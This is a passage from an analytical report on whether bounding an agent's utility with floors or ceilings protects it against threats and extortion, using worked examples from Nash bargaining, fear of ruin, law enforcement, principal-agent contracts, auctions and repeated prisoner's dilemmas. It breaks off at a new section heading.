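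The table shows this for an agent whose utility runs from 0 to 1, when somebody wants a concession that lowers its utility by 0.05. The threat is to reduce the agent's utility to its floor if it refuses, and to leave it alone if it agrees. The offer is to raise the agent's utility to its ceiling if it agrees, and to leave it alone if it refuses.

| Present utility | Largest loss | Largest gain | Credence needed for the threat to work | Credence needed for the offer to work |
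|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 50% | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% | 9.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 5.6% | 33% |

An agent at 0.9 is nearly satisfied, so it is easy to threaten but hard to influence with rewards. The table understates how easy the agent is to threaten because it assumes that the concession always lowers utility by 0.05. As an agent approaches its ceiling, each additional dollar usually adds less utility, so giving up a dollar lowers its utility by less.

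Suppose an agent with no money is at its floor, and each additional billion dollars halves the distance to its ceiling. Its utility is 0.5 with $1 billion, 0.75 with $2 billion and about 0.999 with $10 billion. Someone threatens to destroy everything the agent has unless it pays, and the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the threat is real. With $1 billion, it would pay at most $14 million, or 1.4% of its wealth. With $10 billion, it would pay up to $3.5 billion, or 35%. An agent whose utility equalled its wealth would pay at most 1% of its wealth in both cases.

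The ceiling makes the richer agent easier to extort, but it protects the agent against offers. The agent would pay only about $14.5 million for a 1% chance of unlimited wealth.

An agent at its floor has nothing left to lose, so threats don't work on it. But if the floor is flat, no concession can lower its utility either, and it should agree to anything that gives it some chance of escape. A threatener that has already done its worst could profit by offering to undo the harm in exchange for concessions, much as criminals lock a company's files and then charge for the key. In Armstrong's proposal, a truncated AI that someone had pushed below z might accept terrible terms for a small chance of getting back above it. Those terms could lower U much further without lowering the AI's truncated utility.

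### Uncertainty about the bounds

The discussion under the LessWrong question *how do bounded utility functions work if you are uncertain* concerns whether an agent needs to know how close it is to its bounds. The questioner imagines two altruists with the same bounded utility function. A lives in a world full of misery, and B lives in a utopia. A mugger threatens each of them with a vast amount of suffering, and the questioner asks whether they should require the same credence in the threat before giving in.

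If the concession lowers A's and B's utility by the same amount, their cut-offs should differ. When A is at 0.1, B is at 0.9 and the concession lowers utility by 0.05, the cut-offs in the table are 50% for A and 5.6% for B. The person answering the question also expected the cut-offs to differ, but thought this would rarely matter because most universes are far from both bounds.

The same person had argued earlier that being close to a bound needn't change an agent's decisions, since rescaling all its utilities makes no difference. This is true if everything at stake shrinks in the same proportion. In the example with billions of dollars, an agent with $5 billion would pay as much to avert a threat to destroy $1 billion as an agent with $10 billion would. But the richer agent would pay more to avert a threat to destroy everything, since it has more to lose.

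The questioner worried about the objection that bounds make an agent's choices depend on things it cannot affect. In the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson's version, an altruist whose utility has a ceiling would have to study ancient Egypt to find out how close the world already is to that ceiling. The questioner found this implausible and hoped that a bounded agent could dismiss a mugger without research.

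One reply in the discussion called it confusing to say that an agent doesn't know its own utility function. The agent knows the function but not the state of the world, so it can treat the problem as ordinary uncertainty. An agent that thinks its utility is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3 should use the average, 0.6. On a scale from 0 to 1, it has 0.6 to lose and 0.4 to gain, which still add up to 1. If its credence in the threat is 10% in either case, it should give up at most 0.06 on average. It can decide this without visiting Egypt, though what it would find there could change its answer.

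This gives a threatener another way to increase its leverage. If it persuades the agent that the agent's utility is definitely 0.9, the agent should be willing to give up as much as 0.09, even though the threatener hasn't made the agent better off or the threat more credible.

The questioner also describes a mugging scenario from a writer called Benya, which uses the same kind of uncertainty to make an offer more attractive. Someone has lived for an immensely long time in a utopia and believes they are within a millionth of their utility ceiling, so an ordinary offer can add at most 0.000001 to their utility. A mugger tells them that their memories are false, that they have lived for a much shorter time, and that he will greatly extend their life for five dollars. If he is right, their utility might really be 0.2, and he could add almost 0.8. A one in a trillion chance of this is worth about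 0.0000000000008. Five dollars may be worth even less than that to someone so close to the ceiling.

A long and happy life can also provide evidence against a mugger's claim. The person answering the question imagined an immortal who had observed about 10^100 lives, none with the power the mugger claimed. The immortal should give the claim a credence of at most 10^−100, and probably much less.

An agent might instead be unsure what it ought to value, and so where its floor should be. Suppose it puts two utility functions on a common scale, then gives 99.9% of the weight to one with a floor and 0.1% to one without. The weighted average has no floor, so a threatener can make up for the small weight by threatening a loss a thousand times as large. The designers would have to put a floor under the average itself.

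## Do bounded agents give up less when they bargain under threat?

Bounding an agent's utilities affects how much it gives up under threat only if the bounds change the size of the threatened harm relative to the concession. Shrinking all the utilities in proportion has no effect, because rescaling a utility function leaves every choice unchanged. Different ways of bounding utility can have opposite effects on how much the agent gives up.

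### Truncation and smooth curves

Suppose an agent starts with an unbounded utility, x. One way to bound it is to truncate it, here by treating every value below −6 as −6 and every value above 6 as 6. Another is to replace x with 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that is steepest at x = 0 and flattens towards 0 as x falls and towards 1 as x rises.

Suppose someone demands a concession that would lower x by 1 and threatens to push x down to −10 if the agent refuses. Assuming the agent is safe if it complies, the table shows how credible the threat must be before the agent gives in.

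| Present x | No bounds | Truncated at −6 and 6 | Smooth curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 20% | 100% | 63% |
| 0 | 10% | 17% | 46% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 9.1% | 1.1% |

Truncation makes the agent harder to threaten in all three positions. At x = 5, for example, it reduces the threatened loss from 15 to 11 and leaves the loss from conceding at 1. The smooth curve protects the agent better than truncation at x = 0, but at x = 5 it makes the agent about six times easier to threaten than it was without bounds, because the threatened loss goes from 15 times the loss from conceding to 88 times. The agent is then on the flat upper part of the curve, where conceding lowers its utility by only 0.011, while the threat would still lower it from nearly 1 to nearly 0.

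Truncation has a similar effect on an agent that is already above its ceiling. At x = 8, the truncated agent can give up two units of x without losing any utility, so it will hand them over to anyone whose threat it believes even slightly.

### Fear of ruin

Economists have a measure of how much an agent will pay to avoid losing everything. It first appeared in a study of taxation by majority vote, Kurz and Aumann (1977), in *Power and Taxes*, where each citizen has a basic right that stops the majority from taking their income arbitrarily. Foncel and Treich (2005), in *Fear of Ruin*, examine the measure in detail. For an agent with wealth w, fear of ruin is

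[u(w) − u(0)]/u′(w),

where u′(w) is marginal utility, the utility of one more dollar. The numerator is the distance from the agent's present utility to its utility with nothing, which is u − m in this report's notation. Giving up z dollars costs the agent roughly z × u′(w) in utility, if z is small. The agent should therefore pay to remove a small probability p of ruin as long as z is no more than p times its fear of ruin.

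Fear of ruin doesn't change if all of an agent's utilities shrink by the same factor. For a risk-neutral agent, whose utility rises by the same amount with every dollar, it equals wealth. A risk-averse agent values each extra dollar less than the last, and its fear of ruin is higher. Foncel and Treich show that fear of ruin also rises as an agent gets richer.

The effect can be very large with constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, which Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends aiming for when training AIs. A CARA agent's utility is u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where a larger α means more risk aversion. It has a ceiling at 1, and a floor at 0 if wealth can't fall below zero. (The agent in the previous section that halved its distance to the ceiling with every extra billion dollars had CARA utility.)

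Suppose a CARA agent with α = 0.01 has $500. Its fear of ruin is (e^5 − 1)/0.01, or about $14,700, compared with $500 for a risk-neutral agent with the same wealth. To remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of losing everything, the CARA agent would pay $1.46 and the risk-neutral agent would pay $0.05.

For larger risks the approximation breaks down, and the payment z has to come from the exact condition,

u(w − z) = (1 − p)u(w) + p·u(0).

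This is the break-even condition for a threat that ends if the target complies, with p as the target's credence q1. With CARA utility, the solution is

z = (1/α) ln(1 + p(e^(αw) − 1)).

At a 50% risk, the CARA agent pays about $431 to be safe, leaving it with $69, while the risk-neutral agent pays $250. At a 5% risk, the CARA agent pays about $212 and the risk-neutral agent pays $25. The gap is proportionally largest for unlikely threats, which are the ones a floor is supposed to help with. The risk-neutral agent gives in to a demand for $25 at a credence of 5%, but the CARA agent gives in at only 0.2%.

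The curvature of the utility function causes this, not the bounds. The agents in the next table all have $500 and can't have less than $0, so each has a floor. Some also have a ceiling.

| Utility of w dollars | Ceiling? | Payment to remove a 50% risk | Payment to remove a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | No | $250 | $25 |
| w up to $1,000, then flat | Yes | $250 | $25 |
| CARA with α = 0.0001 | Yes | $253 | $26 |
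| CARA with α = 0.01 | Yes | $431 | $212 |
| ln(1 + w) | No | $479 | $134 |

The two CARA agents have the same floor and ceiling, but one pays almost exactly what a risk-neutral agent would and the other pays far more. The logarithmic agent has no ceiling and still pays more than any of the others to remove a 50% risk.

An agent with a strongly curved utility function is much less interested in large gains. Foncel and Treich describe a companion measure, due to Michael Jones-Lee, for small stakes and very large prizes. The measure is marginal utility divided by the distance from current utility to its ceiling. For a CARA agent, it equals α at every level of wealth. If α is 0.01, the agent would pay only about $5 for a 5% chance of unlimited wealth.

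Uncertainty about the future can make a risk-averse agent less fearful. Foncel and Treich show that an agent's fear of ruin falls if it faces another risk only when it avoids ruin, provided that it is "prudent". This means that the other risk raises the expected value it places on an extra dollar. If a coin toss will settle whether our CARA agent has $400 or $600, it pays about $388 to remove a 50% risk of losing everything, rather than the $431 it would pay with a certain $500. It pays less because the future it is protecting is worth a little less to it and the money it would hand over is worth more.

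### Nash bargaining with chosen threats

These payments are the most that the target would give up if the threatener named a price and refused to negotiate. If the two sides bargain, the target may give up less. Dasgupta and Maskin (2007), in *Bargaining and Destructive Power*, trace the theory of such bargaining to two papers by the mathematician John Nash, from 1950 and 1953.

Nash's solution starts from the disagreement point, the pair of utilities that the two sides get if they fail to agree. It selects the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over that point. *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes* (Volij and Winter, 2002) lists four axioms that together single out this rule. No alternative agreement may be better for both sides. If the problem looks the same from both sides, they must do equally well. Removing options that the two sides would not have chosen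 must not change the agreement. Rescaling either side's utilities must not change it either.

The last axiom means that proportional shrinking doesn't help an agent in bargaining either. Volij and Winter imagine two agents dividing 50 poker chips, each worth one cent. If the second agent's chips become worth two cents each, and both agents' preferences are linear in money, Nash's solution still divides the chips the same way. The change doubles both what the second agent could gain and what it could lose by holding out.

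In Nash's 1953 model, the two sides choose the disagreement point by each committing, before they negotiate, to a threat it will carry out if the talks fail. They then reach an agreement, so neither side carries out its threat, but the threats still determine how much each side gets.

Suppose a target and a threatener have $10 to divide, and each one's utility equals its gain or loss in dollars. If they don't agree, the threatener will carry out a threat that leaves the target at −10 and costs the threatener 2. If the target receives x dollars, the product of the gains is

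(x + 10)(12 − x),

which is largest when x is 1. The target gets $1 and the threatener gets $9, and each is 11 better off than if the talks had failed. Without any threats, they would have received $5 each.

If the target's utility has a floor at −4, the product becomes (x + 4)(12 − x), and the target gets $4, four times its share without the floor. The floor also stops the threatener from gaining by threatening something worse. Without the floor, a threat that would leave the target at −30, at the same cost to the threatener, would make the target give up the whole $10 and pay another $9 from its own savings.

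But the threatener no longer needs such an expensive threat. If it costs the threatener a dollar to do five dollars' worth of harm, it can now bring the target to its floor for $0.80 instead of $2. Disagreement then costs the threatener less, so the target gets $3.40 rather than $4.

A floor can help the threatener too. If the threatener's utility couldn't fall below −1, carrying out its original threat would hurt it only half as much. A target with a floor at −4 would then get $3.50, and a target without one would get 50 cents.

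The curvature of the target's utility function weakens its bargaining position even when nobody makes a threat. Suppose our CARA agent, with α = 0.01, has nothing and is dividing $1,000 with a risk-neutral partner. If they disagree, neither gets anything. Nash's solution gives the CARA agent about $218 and its partner $782. With $10,000 to divide, the CARA agent would get only about $457, because its utility at that point is so close to its upper bound that it has little reason to hold out for more.

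Foncel and Treich explain this in terms of fear of ruin. Each time an agent asks for a little more, it risks losing everything it has won so far, and the agent with more fear of ruin stops sooner. Nash's solution makes the two agents' fear of ruin equal. At $218, the CARA agent's fear of ruin is $782, the same as its partner's.

A threat to destroy what the target already owns creates the same problem. If a risk-neutral threatener can destroy the CARA agent's $500 at no cost to itself, the two are in effect dividing that $500, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. The CARA agent pays about $350 and keeps about $150. A risk-neutral target would pay $250, even though its floor is also at zero dollars.

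### When risk aversion is a disadvantage

The CARA agent's poor results are an instance of a general theorem. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that when one bargainer becomes more risk-averse, the other does better. *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) restates the result for Nash's solution and for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the CARA agent gets about $175 of the $1,000, even less than under Nash's.

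Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, reaches a similar conclusion without Nash's axioms. In his model, each player chooses how tough to be, and being tougher always raises the risk that the talks break down. The more risk-averse player gets a smaller share.

Rausser and Simon argue that the theorem is fragile because it requires one bargainer to be more averse than the other to *every* risk. They find that under Nash's solution, how well an agent does depends on its attitude to bad outcomes, including a breakdown of the talks. They show that for any bargainer, there is another who does better against every opponent despite being more averse to all risks except those involving a breakdown or something comparably bad.

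A floor can help a risk-averse agent here. Suppose the CARA agent treats having any amount below $100 as no worse than having $100. It is as risk-averse as before about amounts above $100, but it loses less utility if bargaining breaks down, so its share of the $1,000 rises from $218 to $307. With the floor at the utility of $300, it gets $482, nearly as much as a risk-neutral agent, but it no longer cares whether it has $300 or nothing.

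The floor similarly lowers the payments in the earlier example. With $500 and a floor at the utility of $100, the CARA agent pays about $332 to remove a 50% risk of ruin and about $130 to remove a 5% risk. Both are well below what it paid without the floor, but still well above the $250 and $25 that a risk-neutral agent pays.

The theorem also assumes that the agreement is safe. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) showed that the result can reverse when an agreement might leave one side worse off than disagreement would. A risk-averse player then needs better terms to accept the risk.

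Suppose the CARA agent has $500 and is negotiating over a joint venture with a risk-neutral partner. The venture has a 90% chance of producing $200 for the two to share, and a 10% chance of costing the CARA agent $200, which the partner can't reimburse. Nash's solution gives the CARA agent $158 of the $200 if the venture succeeds, while a risk-neutral agent in its place would get $111. If the $200 were certain, the CARA agent would get $79 and a risk-neutral agent in its place would get $100.

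Some deals with a threatener are risky. A target that hands over its means of defence in return for a promise of safety could end up worse off than if it had refused. If the target is risk-averse, the threatener might have to offer guarantees or accept a smaller concession. But risk aversion helps the target only if a broken promise would leave it worse off than the threatened harm would. A target that expects to lose everything by refusing doesn't have this reason to hold out.

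The result is also less reliable when neither side knows how risk-averse the other is. The economist Martin Osborne studied a model of this situation in which each side waits for the other to give way. He found that a player can be worse off when its opponent is more risk-averse, and that a player may want to appear more risk-averse than it is.

Volij and Winter have a more basic objection. When two risk-averse agents divide a dollar, Nash's solution gives each a definite amount, so it is odd that their attitudes to risk should affect the outcome. Fear that the talks will break down could explain this, but the probability of a breakdown isn't part of Nash's model. Expected utility theory also uses the same curve to describe how an agent feels about risk and how much it values additional money. Volij and Winter instead use a theory by Menahem Yaari that separates the two. In that theory, if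 both agents are already risk-averse, becoming more so doesn't change Nash's solution.

So the $218 depends on the assumption that agents maximise expected utility. The case for floors in the earlier sections depends on the same assumption, so someone who accepts that case can't easily reject the assumption here.

Fear of ruin can make an agent more dangerous as well as more willing to pay. Foncel and Treich discuss a conflict game, based on work by Stergios Skaperdas, in which two agents each divide a resource between arms and productive use. The winner takes a prize that depends on the remaining productive resources, and the loser gets nothing. If the prize depends on both sides' resources in the same way, the agent with more fear of ruin spends more on arms and is more likely to win. If two identical agents both become more fearful, their total spending on arms rises and the prize shrinks.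 A target with a strongly curved utility function that can prepare for a fight may therefore spend its money on defence instead of paying the threatener.

### Making the bargain depend less on threats

One could change how the two sides reach an agreement instead of changing the target's utility function. In the $10 example, the target did badly because the agreement rewarded the threatener for having a more harmful threat. In the forum post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor looks for a bargaining rule that doesn't reward more harmful threats.

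The post starts from the CoCo value, a rule for games in which the players can pay each other. Both sides cooperate to make their total payoff as large as possible, then share the gain equally. They measure this gain against the outcome of a hypothetical fight in which each side tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's. The rule gives every player a reason to invent nastier weapons, because acquiring a weapon that the player has no wish to use, but that its opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid, entitles the player to demand $500.

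Diffractor traces the problem to one of the axioms behind the rule, that having more options should never leave a player with less. The axiom fails in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver whose car has no steering wheel can't swerve, so a sensible opponent will. If the car did have a steering wheel, the opponent could demand that the driver swerve some of the time. Similarly, you might pay a lot to someone who was unavoidably about to hurt you, but that is no reason to pay someone who could choose not to hurt you.

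The proposed remedy is to use a disagreement point at which each side does what is best for itself, given what the other does. The two sides then share the gains over that point equally. In the $10 example, carrying out the threat would cost the threatener $2 and bring it nothing, so it doesn't carry out the threat at the disagreement point. Both sides therefore get zero if they disagree, and the target gets $5 if they agree. This is more than the $4 it got with a floor at −4, and the target doesn't have to become indifferent to any harm.

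Diffractor presents this as a possible way forward, not a solution. A game can have many disagreement points that meet the condition, and it is unclear how the two sides should choose among them. With more than two players, it is also unclear how much each coalition could get by itself, because that depends on whether everyone else cooperates or fights.

One commenter questioned whether threats should be dismissed as not credible. In Chicken, an agent can adopt a policy of driving straight on if bargaining fails, and this may be in its interest if others can foresee it. The commenter also suggested that the disagreement point should reflect what really happens when talks fail, though this is hard to observe if the two sides always reach an agreement.

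The same commenter noted that agents would have a reason to change their own preferences before bargaining. A threatener that came to enjoy hurting the target would no longer be bluffing, and its threat would count under the proposed rule. If carrying out the threat left the threatener $1 better off instead of $2 worse off, a target without a floor would lose the whole $10 and pay an extra 50 cents. With a floor at −4, the target would get $2.50, because the floor limits its loss whatever the threatener's motives are.

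## What is lost when punishments are capped?

Threats are also used to deter wrongdoing. Courts threaten thieves with fines, employers threaten idle workers with dismissal, and trading partners threaten to stop dealing with anyone who cheats. The target makes the same calculation as under extortion. It obeys if c ≤ q1(u − m), where c is now what it would gain by stealing, idling or cheating, and q1 is the probability of punishment if it does. A floor that reduces u − m therefore makes an agent harder to deter from wrongdoing as well as harder to extort.

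Economists have studied this loss of deterrence for decades, usually without mentioning utility floors. They start from limited liability, which means that nobody can take more from a person than that person owns or the law allows.

### Severity and probability

The economist Gary Becker started the modern analysis of punishment in 1968. Fleury (2019) explains in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)* that Becker counted both crime and the fight against it as losses to society. The best policy minimises the total loss, and the state can adjust both how severely it punishes offenders and how likely it is to catch and convict them.

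A larger punishment can, to some extent, make up for a smaller chance of being punished. Suppose someone would gain $1,000 from a crime and cares only about the average outcome. A 10% chance of a $10,000 fine is enough to deter them, and so is a 1% chance of a $100,000 fine. Catching more offenders takes police and courts, while announcing a larger fine costs almost nothing. The cheapest policy therefore seems to be a very large fine that the state rarely collects.

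Raising fines can't make up for catching fewer offenders once the fine exceeds what an offender owns. If a court can seize at most $10,000, a fine of $1 million deters no better than a fine of $10,000, so the state has to catch at least 10% of offenders to deter a crime that gains them $1,000. (This assumes that they have already spent the $1,000. If the court can recover that too, 9.1% is enough.) Wrongful convictions raise the figure. If courts also take the full $10,000 from 2% of the people who obey the law, the state has to catch at least 12% of those who break it.

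The state can imprison people who have no money to pay a fine, and *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) treats the choice between fines and prison as a basic question in law enforcement. A utility floor is a stricter limit than a lack of money because it applies to every kind of punishment. It can also remove the incentive to stop at a lesser crime, since a kidnapper who already expects the worst possible punishment would expect no extra punishment for killing a witness.

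The shape of the utility function affects deterrence, as it did extortion. The CARA agent from the previous section gave in to unlikely threats of ruin, and for the same reason even a small chance of a ruinous fine would deter it from stealing.

Courts, unlike many extortionists, can spend public money to make punishment more likely. A floor blocks threats that rely on severity to make up for a low probability, so it does less damage to a legal system that catches most offenders than to one that catches few and punishes them severely. The damage also depends on where the floor is set. Armstrong wanted to set his floor below anything that would happen without deliberate malice, and ordinary fines and lost contracts would presumably leave an AI well above that level. If so, the floor would weaken only the most extreme lawful punishments.

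### Harm that exceeds the offender's assets

Limited liability also weakens the incentive to avoid accidents. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed "judgment proof" people and firms, which can't pay in full for the harm they are legally liable for.

Suppose a factory has a 2% chance of causing a $1 million accident, and a precaution costing $5,000 would reduce this to 1%. The precaution is worthwhile because it prevents an average of $10,000 in harm. A factory that expects to pay for the whole accident will take it. But if the factory has only $200,000 in assets, the precaution reduces its expected payment by just $2,000, so the factory skips it and its neighbours bear the extra risk. The factory would need at least $500,000 in assets to have a financial reason to take the precaution.

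Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers two remedies. The state can bar parties without enough assets from a dangerous activity, but this may exclude some who ought to take part. Or it can require participants to carry liability insurance, which tends to encourage care if insurers can see how careful their customers are and to discourage it if they can't.

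An asset requirement ensures that an agent has enough to lose, but it can't raise a bounded agent's possible loss above M − m. Insurance instead replaces an unlikely penalty that the factory couldn't pay with a certain charge that it can. An insurer that could inspect the factory might charge $20,000 a year without the precaution and $10,000 with it. The factory would then spend $5,000 on the precaution to save $10,000 on its premium, even if it had few assets. This could also work on an agent with a utility floor, as long as the premium leaves it well above the floor and somebody can observe what it does.

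### Rare and extreme punishments

Inspection is often impossible, and the principal-agent model in economics describes what an employer can do without it. The employer (the principal) sees how much an employee (the agent) produces, but output also depends on luck, so a bad month doesn't prove that the employee was idle.

Ideally, a risk-averse employee would work hard for a fixed wage and a risk-neutral employer would bear all the risk. But a fixed wage gives the employee no reason to work hard. Making pay depend on output gives them one, but it also exposes them to bad luck, and the employer has to pay them extra to accept that risk. The ideal therefore seems out of reach.

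In *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour*, Mirrlees (1999) showed that under certain conditions, contracts based only on observable results can come as close to the ideal as one likes. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) dates the paper's completion to 1975 and describes how such a contract works. The employer pays a fixed wage unless output falls below a very low cutoff, in which case the employer imposes a harsh punishment. Lowering the cutoff while increasing the punishment keeps the employee working and makes it ever less likely that an employee who did the work will be punished.

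To see how this works, suppose output follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), and idling lowers its average by one standard deviation. Let pH be the probability of punishment for an employee who works hard and pL the probability for one who idles. If hard work costs the employee c in utility and the punishment costs D, working hard is worthwhile when

(pL − pH)D ≥ c.

The smallest punishment that works is D = c/(pL − pH). A hard-working employee still suffers it occasionally, so the contract costs them an average of

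pH × D = c/(pL/pH − 1).

The employer has to pay a higher wage to make up for this. The loss shrinks towards zero if pL/pH grows without limit, as the table shows it does with a normal distribution. The table's last two columns are in multiples of c.

| Cutoff, in standard deviations below a hard worker's average | Chance of punishment if working hard | Chance of punishment if idle | Punishment needed | Average loss to a hard worker |
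|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 50% | 2.9 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 16% | 7.4 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 47 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.13% | 760 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.003% | 32,000 | 0.009 |

Very low output is rare for everyone, but so much rarer for hard workers that it is strong evidence of idling. Stole (1993) proves the general version in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*, and the proof requires that unlimited punishments be possible.

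A floor on utility limits how far the employer can move down the table toward harsher, rarer punishments. If falling from the employee's present utility to the floor is ten times as bad as working hard, the employer can set the cutoff no lower than about 2.2 standard deviations below a hard worker's average output. The average loss to a hard worker is then 0.14, where the burden of working hard is 1. With a floor ten times as deep, the loss is still 0.05. If falling to the floor is less than about 2.6 times as bad as working hard, no cutoff gives the employee enough reason to work hard, because even the best one catches idlers only 38 percentage points more often than hard workers.

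Even without a floor, Mirrlees's scheme can fail. Kadan and Swinkels (2004), in *Moral Hazard with Bounded Payments*, rule the scheme out in their model by assuming that no result is overwhelming evidence of idleness. For example, if the worst result is only five times as likely from an idler as from a hard worker, a hard worker's average loss is at least a quarter of c, however harsh the punishment.

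Few employers would want to use the scheme either. Holmström calls Mirrlees's example extremely unrealistic, although he thinks it points to something missing from the model. The scheme depends on the employee choosing a level of effort once, without knowing how things are going. A salesperson who can see the month's figures could work just hard enough to stay above a very low cutoff. Holmström and Paul Milgrom found that in a model where employees can adjust their effort along the way, the best contract pays the same bonus for every sale. The practical loss from a floor is therefore probably much smaller than Mirrlees's theorem suggests.

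Severe punishment looks more practical when it can't fall on the innocent. Holmström (1979) discusses monitors that detect any shirking with some positive probability, whatever else happens. He considers them of limited interest because they are almost as good as watching the employee directly. But they are that good only if the punishment can be severe enough. For example, a monitor with a 1% chance of catching an idler deters idling only if the employee stands to lose at least a hundred times what they would gain by idling.

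### Side bets in auctions

A floor can also prevent a seller from making buyers reveal what they are willing to pay. In an ordinary auction, a bidder who values the object highly can bid as if they didn't, so the seller usually has to let them keep some of the benefit. Crémer and McLean's *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (1988) gives conditions under which the seller can avoid this and earn as much, on average, as if they knew every bidder's valuation. The method uses lotteries, which work because each bidder can infer something about the others' valuations from their own.

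Suppose two bidders each have a high or a low valuation, with an 80% chance that their valuations match. A bidder with a high valuation could gain an average of $3 by claiming to have a low one. The seller therefore requires anyone who reports a low valuation to accept a side bet, which wins $1 if the other bidder also reports low and loses $4 if the other reports high. The bet is fair for an honest bidder, since 0.8 × $1 equals 0.2 × $4. A liar loses $3 on average, which cancels the gain from lying.

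If the valuations are less closely related, the bets have to be larger. With a 51% chance of a match, the bidder has to win $73.50 if there is a match and lose $76.50 if there isn't. With a 50.1% chance, both amounts are about $750. If the law or a bidder's wealth limits losses to $20, the largest fair bet at 51% costs a liar only 78 cents on average, so lying pays again.

Amarante (2003), in *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions*, credits Robert (1991), in *Continuity in auction design*, with showing that Crémer and McLean's result fails if bidders have limited liability or are risk-averse. An honest bidder who dislikes risk won't accept a large bet at fair odds without extra payment. A bounded agent could cause either problem. Its floor limits how much it can lose, and if its utility function is curved, it may refuse a fair bet even when its utility is far above the floor.

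Losing the side bets is less clearly regrettable than losing deterrence against crime, because when the bets work, the seller takes everything the bidders would have gained from the auction. Like Mirrlees's punishments, the side bets show how much power over an agent the threat of unlimited losses gives, and an extortionist would value that power too.

### Retaliation between partners

People also punish each other without courts or contracts, by refusing to cooperate with someone who has cheated them. The usual model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players each cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting is always better in a single round, but both players may cooperate if each expects the other to respond to a defection by defecting forever.

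Whether this works depends on the discount factor δ, which is how much a player values a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. Cooperating forever yields 3 in every round. Defecting yields 5 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which means that δ must be at least 1/2.

If both players count every payoff below 2 as 2, retaliation lowers a defector's payoff by only 1 per round instead of 2. Cooperation is then stable only if δ is at least 2/3. If δ is the probability of another round, the players must expect an average of at least three rounds instead of two. With a floor at 3, retaliation doesn't lower the defector's payoff at all, so cooperation is never stable.

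Harsher retaliation would help sustain cooperation only among players without a floor. If an outside authority fined cheats so heavily that they got −5 in every later round, a discount factor of 0.2 would be enough for these players to cooperate, but players with a floor at 2 would still need a discount factor of 2/3.

A ceiling has the opposite effect in this game because it reduces the temptation to cheat.

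| How the players count payoffs | Smallest discount factor that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1/2 |
| Below 2 counts as 2 | 2/3 |
| Above 4 counts as 4 | 1/3 |
| Both | 1/2 |

A ceiling at 4 happens to cancel the harm done by a floor at 2, because the gain from cheating lies above the ceiling and the reward for cooperating lies below it. If cheating offered only 4 to begin with, the ceiling would make no difference.

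These figures apply the bounds to each round separately. An agent might instead have a floor on the total value of its future. That floor would weaken retaliation only if years of lost cooperation could lower the total enough to reach it.

A floor can hurt the agent that has it. Suppose δ is 0.6 and only one player has a floor at 2. That player would defect, and a partner who knows this has no reason to cooperate either. Both then get 1 in every round, when they could have had 3. The agent might have done better without its floor, because its partner could then have trusted it to cooperate.

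### Paying more instead

An employer who can't punish an employee any more severely can still make the job more valuable, so that the employee loses more if dismissed. Suppose a dismissed employee ends up with nothing, which has a utility of 0, and working hard lowers utility by 0.05. If idling leads to dismissal with probability p, the employee works hard when p × u(w) is at least 0.05, where u(w) is the utility of the wage, so the wage must be higher when idling is less likely to be detected.

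A ceiling limits how far this can go. The table compares two employees. One gains 0.01 units of utility from every dollar, without limit, and the other has CARA utility with α = 0.01, which can't exceed 1.

| Chance of detecting idleness | Wage needed without a ceiling | Wage needed with CARA utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 | $69 |
| 6% | $83 | $179 |
| 5.1% | $98 | $393 |
| 4% | $125 | No wage is enough |

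At a 5% chance of detection, even the best possible job is barely enough to motivate the CARA employee to work. Below 5%, the employer can motivate the employee only by monitoring it more closely. In general, if an agent's utility ranges from m to M, the detection probability must be at least c/(M − m) to motivate the agent, whatever combination of pay and punishment the employer uses.

Kadan and Swinkels show how employers might shift from punishment to reward. When a minimum payment affects the contract, the best contract pays only that minimum over a range of poor results. If the employer is paying just enough to keep the employee from leaving, raising the minimum slightly makes rewards more generous but limits them to a narrower range of results. If the employer is paying more than that, raising the minimum increases the employee's pay for every result. Kadan and Swinkels also consider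 caps on pay, since a firm can't usually pay a manager more than the firm is worth. A ceiling on an agent's utility has a similar effect, because generous rewards don't motivate an agent that barely values them.

Rewards are an especially poor substitute for punishments in jobs where success means that nothing goes wrong. A guard might let a disaster happen in 0.1% of years if diligent and 1% if lazy. Because this difference is only 0.9 percentage points, the guard's utility after a quiet year has to exceed its utility after a disaster by about 111 times the utility it gives up by being diligent. An employer who creates this gap with a punishment reduces a diligent guard's utility by an average of only 0.11 times that amount, while one who uses a bonus has to pay it in 99.9% of years. *Performance Incentives with Multiple Instruments* reaches a similar conclusion with a more general model,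 in which the main incentive is severe punishment for failure in "guardian" roles and large rewards for success in "star" roles. Capping punishments therefore does the most harm in guardian roles, and a utility ceiling may rule out the very large bonus needed to replace them.

An employer who raises pay to discourage idling also gives the employee more to lose, which makes the employee a better target for extortion by others.

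## Does a floor make threats rarer, or only less effective?

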